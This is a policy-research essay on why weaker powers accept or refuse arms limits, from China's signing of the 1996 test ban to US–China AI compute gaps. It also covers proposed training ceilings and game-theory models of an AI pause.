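The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the hardest case for anyone who expects China to reject limits that favour the leader. It binds every country alike from the day it applies, but each keeps what it has learned from earlier tests, and there the United States was far ahead. (Tong Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, reviews a history of the Chinese programme by the physicist Hui Zhang, who counts 46 tests instead of 45.)

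Sun Xiangli, a physicist in the Chinese weapons complex, compared the nuclear states' programmes in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* and concluded that a test ban would constrain China's more than any other. The test ban was also the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions, according to *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000). China had earlier joined agreements that kept nuclear weapons out of space, Antarctica and the seabed, but these did not really limit its arsenal.

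#### Pressure from abroad

When formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in January 1994, every recognised nuclear power except China had stopped testing. France resumed for a final series from September 1995 to January 1996, after which China was the only country still testing. Governments whose goodwill China wanted criticised its tests. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about possible fallout from the test site at Lop Nor. Japan suspended grant aid after China's May 1995 test. After China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating loans worth about $5.3 billion.

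Gill and Medeiros found that the Chinese government was divided over a nuclear test ban, roughly between soldiers and weapons scientists on one side and diplomats on the other. The soldiers and scientists did not oppose a ban in principle but argued that China was not technically ready. They worried that the United States could maintain its warheads without tests and might later deploy effective missile defenses. The foreign ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a ban would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons and create peaceful conditions for economic growth. The leadership sided with the diplomats.

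China would have stood out if it had refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The United Nations General Assembly approved the text in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China had spent decades presenting itself as a champion of disarmament and of the developing world, and could hardly tell that audience that it needed more nuclear explosions. It could reject three-way negotiations in 2020 without offending the same audience, because most countries also thought the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first.

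#### Finishing the tests first

Pressure did not stop China from testing while its scientists still had work to do. China carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual pace. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999) says this last series was meant to develop smaller, more powerful warheads while China still could. Smaller warheads give a missile greater range and let one missile carry several.

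China's bargaining also gained it time. It asked for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions and held out over verification. In early June 1996 it announced that it would stop testing after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, told arms control colleagues in a 2021 speech that the talks had won the time needed to complete the testing programme. He also recalled a British counterpart calling China the biggest winner of the negotiations. Pekingnology published the speech in *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*. Sha had good reason to present his diplomacy as clever, but the dates support his account.

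Like China, every other nuclear power had a strategy for protecting its arsenal from the test ban, according to the Acronym Institute, and Britain and France wanted permission for safety tests in exceptional circumstances.

By the time it signed the CTBT, China probably thought its nuclear force was sufficient. Zou Yunhua, a military officer on its delegation, writes in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* that the country had already established an effective force for self-defense and wanted to concentrate on its economy. Hui Zhang, in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, finds that China could make smaller and lighter warheads than some analysts had suggested, which would help explain why the leadership overruled its scientists. Wu's complaint about the programme's low technical level could also be right, since a design can be good enough for retaliation and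 still be well behind the most advanced American designs.

China refused to join the partial test ban in 1963, though more than a hundred countries signed it. It had no bomb then, but it had a working arsenal when it signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, which suggests that having a sufficient force mattered a great deal. But China had also changed in other ways. In 1963 it was poor, isolated and outside the United Nations. By the 1990s it wanted trade, loans and a better reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, so foreign opinion influenced it more.

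#### What the ban left free

Refusing would not have closed the gap in test data. At its average rate since 1964, about 1.4 tests a year, China would have needed some 700 years to reach the American total, and about 350 even at its faster 1994 to 1996 rate. Later tests usually yield less information than early ones, so China did not need to match the number. But nobody in Beijing could have thought that a few more years of testing would bring equality.

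The test ban also did not stop China from catching up in other ways. China could produce as many warheads as it wanted from designs it had already tested, and its stockpile has since grown to about 620. Eric Arnett, writing for SIPRI in the 1990s, observed that modernising missiles and other delivery systems had become more important than modernising warheads. The treaty did not limit delivery systems either. A cap on warheads would have blocked the kind of growth China later chose, while the test ban mainly made it technically harder.

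China refused to discuss limits on its arsenal throughout the period, though it was willing to accept another unequal nuclear limit. Gill and Medeiros report that in the early 1980s it said it would consider joining strategic arms talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead, without specifying a number.

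#### Signed but not ratified

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has never taken effect. China had insisted that every state capable of testing join first, including India, which refused. It had also fought hard over possible abuses of on-site inspection. Those inspections can begin only once the treaty takes effect, so China has never had to admit an inspector under it. The case is good evidence that China will accept an unequal limit, but not that it will open its nuclear sites to outsiders.

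Compliance is now also in dispute. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, the day the Vienna talks opened without it. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the treaty's monitors recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart but could not determine their cause. Both were far below the 500 tons of explosive force their network can reliably detect. The Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

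If it is true, China found the ban more burdensome than its signature suggested and cheated slightly, which would make this a weaker example of lasting acceptance. A single explosion of that size would still be far less than the open testing programme that China gave up.

### What separates the two groups

The size of the gap does not separate the weaker powers that accepted limits from those that refused. China accepted a test ban when it was behind 23 to 1 in past tests, while the Soviet Union refused a freeze when it was behind 4 to 1 in missiles. The table compares the five cases on four other conditions. The entries are judgements about how each government saw its position at the time.

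| Weaker side and gap | Compensation | Force already sufficient? | Prospects without the limit | Cost to reputation of refusing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946: no bombs against about nine | American disarmament, but later | No | A bomb within a few years | Modest | Refused |
| Soviet Union, 1964: 4 to 1 in intercontinental missiles | None | Doubtful | Catching up | Low | Refused |
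| Japan, 1922: 5 to 3 in battleship tonnage | No new bases in much of the Pacific | For defense near home | Falling further behind | Worse relations with Washington | Accepted; gave notice in 1934 |
| United States, 1972: 1.4 to 1 in missile launchers | Bombers and multiple warheads left free | Yes | Falling further behind in launchers | Low | Accepted for five years |
| China, 1996: 23 to 1 in nuclear tests | None in the treaty; Japanese aid resumed | Probably, after the last tests | No chance of matching the total | High | Signed but not ratified |

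Whether a country expected to catch up best separates the refusals from the acceptances. Both refusals came from a country that expected to close the gap by its own efforts, while the three acceptances came from countries that expected to fall further behind or could not catch up in the thing being limited. This fits the fact that a state accepting a freeze gives up only what it would otherwise have built. Whether a country already had a sufficient force separates the cases almost as well, since a state that can already defend itself or retaliate risks less by stopping.

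Compensation mattered in 1922 and 1972, and both times it addressed the military problem created by accepting a lower number. China received nothing comparable in the test ban. Its decision depended more on reputation, which played little part in the other cases, perhaps because staying out of a treaty with nearly universal support isolates a state more than refusing a rival's private offer. Gill and Medeiros conclude that China was far less inclined to cooperate without international consensus or pressure.

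On this comparison, China's refusal in 2019 and 2020 was unsurprising. Washington offered no compensation, Chinese experts doubted that their country's nuclear force would survive an attack, the arsenal was growing, and refusing did Beijing little diplomatic harm. Because all four conditions favored refusal, the episode cannot show which of them mattered most.

Washington would also struggle to put China in Japan's position. The Diplomat argued in 2020 that the United States could not threaten to overwhelm China, because China spent a smaller share of its economy on defense than the United States did and could spend more. Japan and the Soviet Union had each strained to keep up with the United States by spending a much larger share than it did.

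For AI, the comparison suggests that whether China expects its disadvantage to shrink or grow matters more than how large it is now. A weaker power that expects to catch up soon would resemble the Soviet Union in 1964. One that expects to fall further behind would be more like Japan in 1922, and might welcome a limit that stops the race.

### A small, hand-picked sample

Five cases are too few to establish any of this. With four conditions and five outcomes, some pattern would probably have appeared by chance. The cases are also not independent, because both refusals were Soviet. The apparent pattern among weaker powers might instead reflect Soviet policy under Stalin and Nikita Khrushchev.

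The entries in the table are also open to dispute, because anyone filling them in knows which powers signed and may judge a force sufficient for that reason. Many Japanese officers in 1922 would have called their own force insufficient, and the Chinese weapons scientists of 1996 wanted more tests. In both countries the answer depended on who won an internal argument, and a different navy minister might have taken Japan out of the conference.

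A different selection of cases could change this conclusion. More than 180 countries have accepted the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons of their own, although it lets five others keep theirs. Counting each of them would make it look normal to accept inferiority. But most were not competing with a nuclear power, and many had a powerful ally to protect them, so their decisions are weak evidence of how a rival in second place would act. Counting every Cold War proposal that a weaker side dismissed within a week would bias the sample toward refusal.

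Bonin (2015) complained in *Balance of Force, Balance of Mind* that political science had no strong theory of why rivals accept limits on their ability to wage war. Coe and Vaynman have since supplied a theory of inspections, but fear of inspectors cannot by itself explain why weaker powers accepted limits in some of these five cases and refused in others. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors both times it refused, but both its fear of inspection and its hope of catching up would have led it to refuse.

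## The US–China compute gap and what AI limits would do to it

In the five historical cases, the weaker side's answer depended largely on whether it expected to catch up. Applying this to AI requires knowing how far behind China is and whether it is gaining. Published figures for the American lead in computing range from about 2:1 to 25:1, depending on what analysts count. Yet the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the best American ones.

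### Chips and computing power

The simplest measure is the number of AI chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million and China 4.6 million, or about 3 to 1. The projection used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis and left out smuggled chips. It also assumed that China would receive 1.9 million H20s and B20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Washington then tightened its export controls and Nvidia's official sales to China paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so the Chinese figure may be too high. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips, data centers and models.)

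Counting chips ignores differences in their performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times that of an H100, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. If every American chip were a B300 and every Chinese chip a 910C, a 3 to 1 American lead in chip count would be a lead of about 10 to 1 in computing power. This conversion is rough because both countries also own many older chips.

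Estimates of total computing power fall a little below that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is about 7 to 1, the same ratio the analyst Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at 9 to 1. In May 2025 Epoch AI found a ratio of 5 to 1 in the performance of known clusters, but that dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's total, according to the website *US vs China*.

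The US–China ratio is lowest when measured by electric power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of all data centers at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. Many of these data centers do ordinary computing, so the comparison is a better measure of China's ability to build and power data centers than of the AI chips inside them.

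China's total is the least certain of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9 million. Trade records are also inconsistent, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the verified Chinese figures as lower bounds.

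American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centers, and Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimate. American companies own many chips abroad too. A treaty that counted chips by territory would leave both out of the national totals, while one that counted by owner would count a chip as American even if its American owner rented it to a Chinese company. As with warheads, the ratio between the two countries depends partly on the counting rule.

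The gap is wider at the largest sites. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the size of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They think it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

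New production is even more unequal. Somala and Bye (2026) found in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is producing about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia this year.

| Measure | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Power of all data centers, end of 2026 (Everlyn and colleagues) | 2.3 to 1 |
| Number of AI chips, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 3.1 to 1 |
| Known AI clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | 5 to 1 |
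| AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 7 to 1 |
| All AI compute, October 2026 (Parrack) | 9 to 1 |
| Largest data center, November 2026 (Cottier and Bye) | 14 to 1 |
| Output in 2026, Nvidia to Huawei (Somala and Bye) | 25 to 1 |

For a treaty between states, the most useful estimates of the US–China compute ratio are 7 or 9 to 1, because they cover whole countries and adjust for chip quality. China is therefore about as far behind in AI compute as in nuclear weapons, where the total American inventory is about eight times China's.

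### Why the models are closer than the chips

Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones in capability by an average of seven months since 2023. In November 2026, Wang put the lag at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of up to nine. The gap looks much smaller in the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey. *US vs China* reports that the index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The index used Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers to the same question. Two models can score almost equally there and still differ a lot on long, difficult tasks, so the lag in months is probably the better guide.

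A lag of seven months is still surprisingly short for a country with a seventh or a ninth of the compute. CSIS explains this by arguing that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the American leaders. It compares this with nuclear deterrence, which does not require China to have parity either. CSIS thought that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American ones at the time, and possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

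The first half of that forecast has come true. Horinger has about 113,000 chips. But Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, more than half of what all of China had at the end of 2025. China could still match it by collecting chips from across the country, but many would be smuggled, and they would include several incompatible kinds. CSIS expected this approach to fail by about 2030, when it thought a single model might need millions of chips.

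American compute, meanwhile, is less concentrated than the national total suggests. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories do not use much of it, and Parrack estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. That ratio fits the observed lag well. Suppose a company's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and its rival has r times as much. The company then reaches the rival's present level after

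t = ln r / ln g years

Sales of new computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Better methods have historically cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three a year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025. Multiplying the two gives g = 7.5. At that rate, a compute gap of r = 3.5 amounts to a delay of t = 0.62 years, or seven and a half months, and even r = 9 would mean only 13 months.

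The close fit may be partly luck. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies' compute grows as fast as everyone else's, and it leaves out distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese developers that distil American models would lag less than if they relied on their chips alone.

The rest of the American advantage is the ability to use AI more widely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than individual training runs. A country short of chips can still train one excellent model, but it will have fewer chips left to run it and try new ideas. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That gap is much closer to the gap in chips than to the gap between models.

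### Which way the gap is moving

If China had to rely on its own factories, it would fall further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to drop from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to perhaps 1% in 2028 unless it can get foreign memory chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If Nvidia has a similar share of new production, Huawei is adding only about 2.5% of the world's new capacity, while China holds about 10% of the existing stock.

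Imports could change this. CFR also estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute, measured by power, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. Its other assumptions leave the United States with about 69%, or 4.6 times China's share. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans a data centre of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

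Both forecasts depend on what Washington decides to sell. China in 2026 therefore looks less like the Soviet Union in 1964, which could close its gap on its own, and somewhat more like Japan in 1922. But Chinese planners may have more confidence in China's industry than American analysts do.

### Freezes and caps on growth

If the world's present AI compute is 100 units, the United States has 72 and China has 10. The table shows how much each would have in two years. In the first two rows, there is no limit and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold each year. In the second row, China gets only 4% of the new capacity, a little more than Huawei's output alone would provide.

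| After two years | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, both keep their shares | 450 | 62.5 | 7.2 | 387.5 |
| No limit, China gets 4% of new capacity | 450 | 31 | 14.5 | 419 |
| Freeze at the present level | 72 | 10 | 7.2 | 62 |
| Each may grow by 50% a year | 162 | 22.5 | 7.2 | 139.5 |
| Each may add 10 units a year | 92 | 30 | 3.1 | 62 |

A freeze on chip stocks would lock in China's inferiority, just as a freeze on warheads would have. But only China would have given anything up in a 2020 warhead freeze, while a chip freeze would require the United States to forgo 378 units over two years and China between 21 and 52.5. If the forecast in the second row is right, a chip freeze would also keep China from falling to half its present relative position.

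A freeze would lengthen China's lag in months, even though the difference in capability at any moment would stay the same. Compute would stop growing but methods would keep improving, so g in the formula would fall from 7.5 to 3. A company with 3.5 times less compute than its rival would then need almost 14 months to reach the rival's present level, nearly twice as long as before. Negotiators who measured the gap in months would therefore conclude that the freeze had made it worse.

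The effect of a cap on growth depends on whether it is set as a percentage or an amount. If both countries grow by the same percentage, the ratio between their stocks stays the same and the difference widens. If both add the same amount, the difference stays the same and the ratio falls quickly, because ten units would double China's stock in a year and add only 14% to the American one. On the assumptions in the second row, however, China would obtain only about 6 units in the first year without help. The cap would then restrain only the United States, but China would gain little from its unused allowance unless someone sold it the chips.

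### A common ceiling on each training run

A common ceiling on AI training treats the US and China equally only if both can reach it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the Horinger site's rated speed as 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. The table assumes that a single training run uses all of Horinger or Colossus 2 and achieves half the site's rated speed.

| Size of the run | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
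|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 14 days | 1 day |
| 10^27 FLOP | 145 days | 10 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 4 years | 103 days |

A single Chinese site could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest strict threshold in *How to Catch a GPU*. A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would apply to both countries but constrain only the United States, unless China joined several sites together.

If a ceiling on training compute were set at a level both countries can reach, a Chinese developer could train a model with as much compute as any American developer, and American companies would not be allowed to use their larger clusters to exceed it. This is the AI counterpart of a common ceiling on warheads set above the size of China's arsenal.

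A country must give up warheads that exceed a ceiling, but chips left idle by a training ceiling can still do other work. In Parrack's example, China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research and development. That leaves China with half a unit for running models and the United States with 8.5, so the American advantage rises from 9 to 1 in total compute to 17 to 1 in compute available for use. Cutting the same number of warheads from each side would worsen the ratio in the same way. Parrack thinks the surplus compute could supply many more AI workers to the American economy and, if necessary, the armed forces.

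Spare chips also allow more experiments. Parrack estimates that an American company's 3.5-fold compute advantage makes its research about 1.9 times faster, roughly the square root of the advantage. Under a training ceiling, the country that found better methods could train a more capable model with the same permitted number of operations.

The United States' remaining advantage would be breakout, the ability to train large models quickly if the agreement collapsed. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in ten days, while Horinger would need almost five months. China would therefore be in a much worse position once the treaty ended, even though it had an equal right to train under it. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan partly for this reason.

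### Two kinds of pause

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable systems, American models would remain better by roughly the progress the field had made in the previous six to nine months. If the agreement did not also cover chips, the United States could keep adding compute to run its better models for more people.

Such a pause might be hard to maintain against the weaker side. China could improve its models by distilling American ones or stealing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can do this. A rule that barred China from reaching a level American companies already sold to the public would also be hard to defend as fair.

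The alternative is a ceiling at the leader's present level. American developers would stop, Chinese developers would continue until their best model was as good, and then both would wait. Based on recent lags, catching up would take six to nine months, or somewhat longer if Chinese developers depend on learning from new American models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the United States could pause on its own for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

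This would end the capability gap but not the compute gap. It would also require a test for when China had caught up, and the date would depend heavily on the test chosen. By Arena's votes, China had almost caught up in March 2026, while Wang still saw a lag of six to nine months in November. Each government would favor the measure that gave it more time.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

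Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wrote the most detailed draft treaty to stop its development. The draft combines several of the limits above. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

The draft sets two thresholds for new training. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. Both countries had already passed the upper threshold when the draft appeared. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Horinger could reach the limit in an afternoon, so the rule would make China fully equal to the United States in new training.

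The draft would let people keep using existing AI models, and many of the best American ones took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. China could not legally train new models on that scale to match them, though the same limit would apply to new American models. The draft concedes that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would give up the lead it might expect to build, but it would keep most of the lead it had on the day of signing. It would lose more if existing models turned out to be dangerous. The draft acknowledges that governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and the United States has far more chips for running them.

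The same chip monitoring rule would apply to both countries. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would pose little danger for a while. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country may own, so the United States would still have more chips than China.

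The United States would have about seven times as much compute as China to open to inspection, but disclosure might be harder for China. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute, and CSIS expects Beijing to keep its real capacity obscure, perhaps by hiding clusters in industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use would disguise them. However, large data centers are already harder to hide than mobile missiles. Cottier and Bye learned a good deal about Horinger from space, including which of its cooling fans were turning.

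The research restrictions are the hardest part to assess. The draft would ban work on more capable general AI because more efficient training methods would otherwise make the compute thresholds ineffective. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, as it has historically, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

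A country short of chips has the most to gain from methods that use fewer of them, and CSIS expects China to look for such methods to get around American controls. A ban on research would prevent this, and would also deprive the United States of the faster research that its extra chips make possible. With a training ceiling but no research ban, American companies would probably find the better methods first, so China might prefer the ban if it could trust the inspectors to enforce it in California. The draft proposes to check compliance through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

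The agreement would do least about breakout, in which a country leaves and quickly races ahead with the chips it kept. The draft grants that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties scrapped their chips and the factories that make them. It rejects this option to preserve the safe uses of AI and relies on enforcement instead. The country with more chips would therefore be able to break out faster.

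### How chips differ from warheads

Warheads can last for decades with maintenance, but chips lose their importance much faster because newer ones are better and more numerous. If the world's stock grows 2.5 times a year, the chips in use today will make up 16% of the total in two years and 6% in three. By January 2026, Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Older chips are still useful, though. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that clusters of Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, are only about 1.5 times better for training than clusters of the previous generation.

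This ageing affects any limit on chips. A freeze on the number of chips would let each country replace old ones with better ones, which favors the country that can buy the best. If the United States swapped every H100 for a B300, it would have 2.5 times the compute under the same limit. A freeze on total computing capacity would prevent that. The parties would also have to watch chip factories as closely as data centers, since the side that makes more chips can rebuild faster if the agreement fails. The gap in chip production is wider than the gap in existing stocks.

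Chips, unlike warheads, also have civilian uses. Google and Meta run advertising and recommendations on the same chips that train models, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes, and cloud companies rent them to all kinds of customers. A limit on chips would therefore reduce a country's economic growth as well as its military strength. Staying at 320 warheads would not make China poorer, but being held to a tenth of the world's AI compute might leave it behind in every industry that comes to depend on AI. Civilian use also makes a reserve of chips easy to justify, because a government preparing for breakout could truthfully say that its search engines and hospitals use them.

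Finally, a small stock of AI chips may protect a country less than a small nuclear arsenal does. A few hundred survivable warheads can keep a country fairly safe from a much larger arsenal. CSIS's comparison with deterrence assumes that some number of chips is also enough, but by its own account that number rises from 100,000 to millions by 2030. Much of AI's military value could also depend on how a country's systems compare with its rival's. Parrack imagines the United States assigning several AI defenders to every Chinese attacker, in which case a second-best system protects its owner less as the other side's advantage grows. A data center is also a large, fixed target that needs constant power.

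A small amount of compute might still have some use. People can copy a trained model and hide it on a few chips, which they cannot do with a missile silo, and a modest system might do serious damage in a cyberattack. No one knows whether that threat would deter a stronger rival. China had decades of evidence that a small nuclear force could keep it safe, but no country has comparable evidence about AI.

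## Models of whether the side behind in AI would join

Without such a record, researchers have used game theory to ask when a country behind in AI would agree to stop. A game lists the players, their possible moves, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of moves. An outcome is stable if neither player could do better by changing only its own move. A game can show which beliefs would make joining a limit worthwhile, but it cannot predict what China will do, because the payoffs are assumptions.

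### From equal rivals to a leader and a follower

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start with two identical countries. Each chooses between a careful pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence, which could replace people in most mental work, receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerated, both also pay c for the added danger. A careful country facing an accelerating one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

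(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, if A − B is 10 and x is 0.3, the left side is 2. If c is below 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is above 2, neither gains by accelerating while the other is careful, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. In that case, assurance that the other country will be careful matters more than punishment for accelerating.

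Abraham and colleagues leave unequal countries to future work, but inequality matters because it changes what a halt is worth to each side. In the LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and an AI that escapes the winner's control leaves both sides with −D. If nobody builds, both get zero. If the probability of losing control is q, breaking a halt has a negative expected value once q exceeds W/(W + D), which is 10% if D is nine times W. This threshold is the same for both countries, however far apart they are.

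The leader has less reason than the follower to want a halt at all. If the leader would win a race 75% of the time and D is nine times W, the leader prefers racing to a halt unless q is above about 5%. The follower expects to lose, so it prefers a halt even if AI is perfectly safe.

A follower thus has a reason to refuse a limit and a reason to join one. If it joins, it may lose the chance to catch up, but the limit also stops a leader that would probably have beaten it. The essay covers only the reason to join, because it assumes that a halt leaves neither country worse off. A real limit could preserve the leader's advantage for years.

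### When fear of losing control outweighs the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states seeking superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically important work. The leader and the follower (the paper's "Frontrunner" and "Laggard") each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and reaches 1 if the winner takes everything. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C, a probability based on surveys of AI researchers.

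The gap between the states determines the odds. If both make the same move, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

If Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.2 and W = 1, the leader wins 73% of the time and the follower 27%, so the follower's expected payoff if both pause is 0.27. If the follower races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 44%, and its expected payoff is 0.44 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is 0.31 when C is 1, so the follower races, and 0.24 when C is 2, so it pauses. The follower switches from racing to pausing when C is about 1.57, which means the harm from losing control is roughly one and a half times the benefit of a safe victory.

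The table gives the lowest C at which each state would pause, using the same formulas.

| | Leader | Follower | Either state, if they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses | 0 | 1.57 | 0.76 |
| Pauses even if the other races | 0.70 | 3.63 | 2.16 |

The follower is harder to persuade to pause because racing greatly improves its chance of winning, whereas the leader would be risking a victory it would probably have had anyway. If C is between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Above 1.57, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

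Closing the gap would make the follower willing to join at half the cost, but the pause would be less secure. At C = 2, the unequal pair pauses, while the equal pair might pause or might race because each side expects the other to race.

The other assumptions matter as much as the gap. If losing were less bad (W = 0.7), the follower's threshold for joining a pausing leader would fall from 1.57 to 0.80. If the route to superintelligence were more certain (σ = 0.1), the threshold would rise to 3.56, because a burst of speed would then improve the follower's chances more.

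The model omits the complaint most relevant to China, that a pause could lock the follower into second place. It gives the leader a 73% chance of winning and the follower 27%, whether both sides race or both pause. The follower may be tempted to cheat, but it never loses ground by complying. If a pause instead cut the follower's chance of eventually winning from 27% to 20%, its threshold for joining would rise from 1.57 to about 2.6, meaning it would have to fear loss of control considerably more before it joined.

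### A pause in which compute keeps growing

Any pause also has to hold despite the temptation to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind who agree to stop improving their AI while they continue safety research and keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

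A follower that secretly resumes work closes the gap G at a speed of a + δG, where a is its own research and δG is what it learns from the leader's more advanced models. Gan sets these terms so that the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With these values, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader's models. Its progress slows as the gap narrows because it has less left to learn, so catching up takes twice as long as its six-month lag would suggest.

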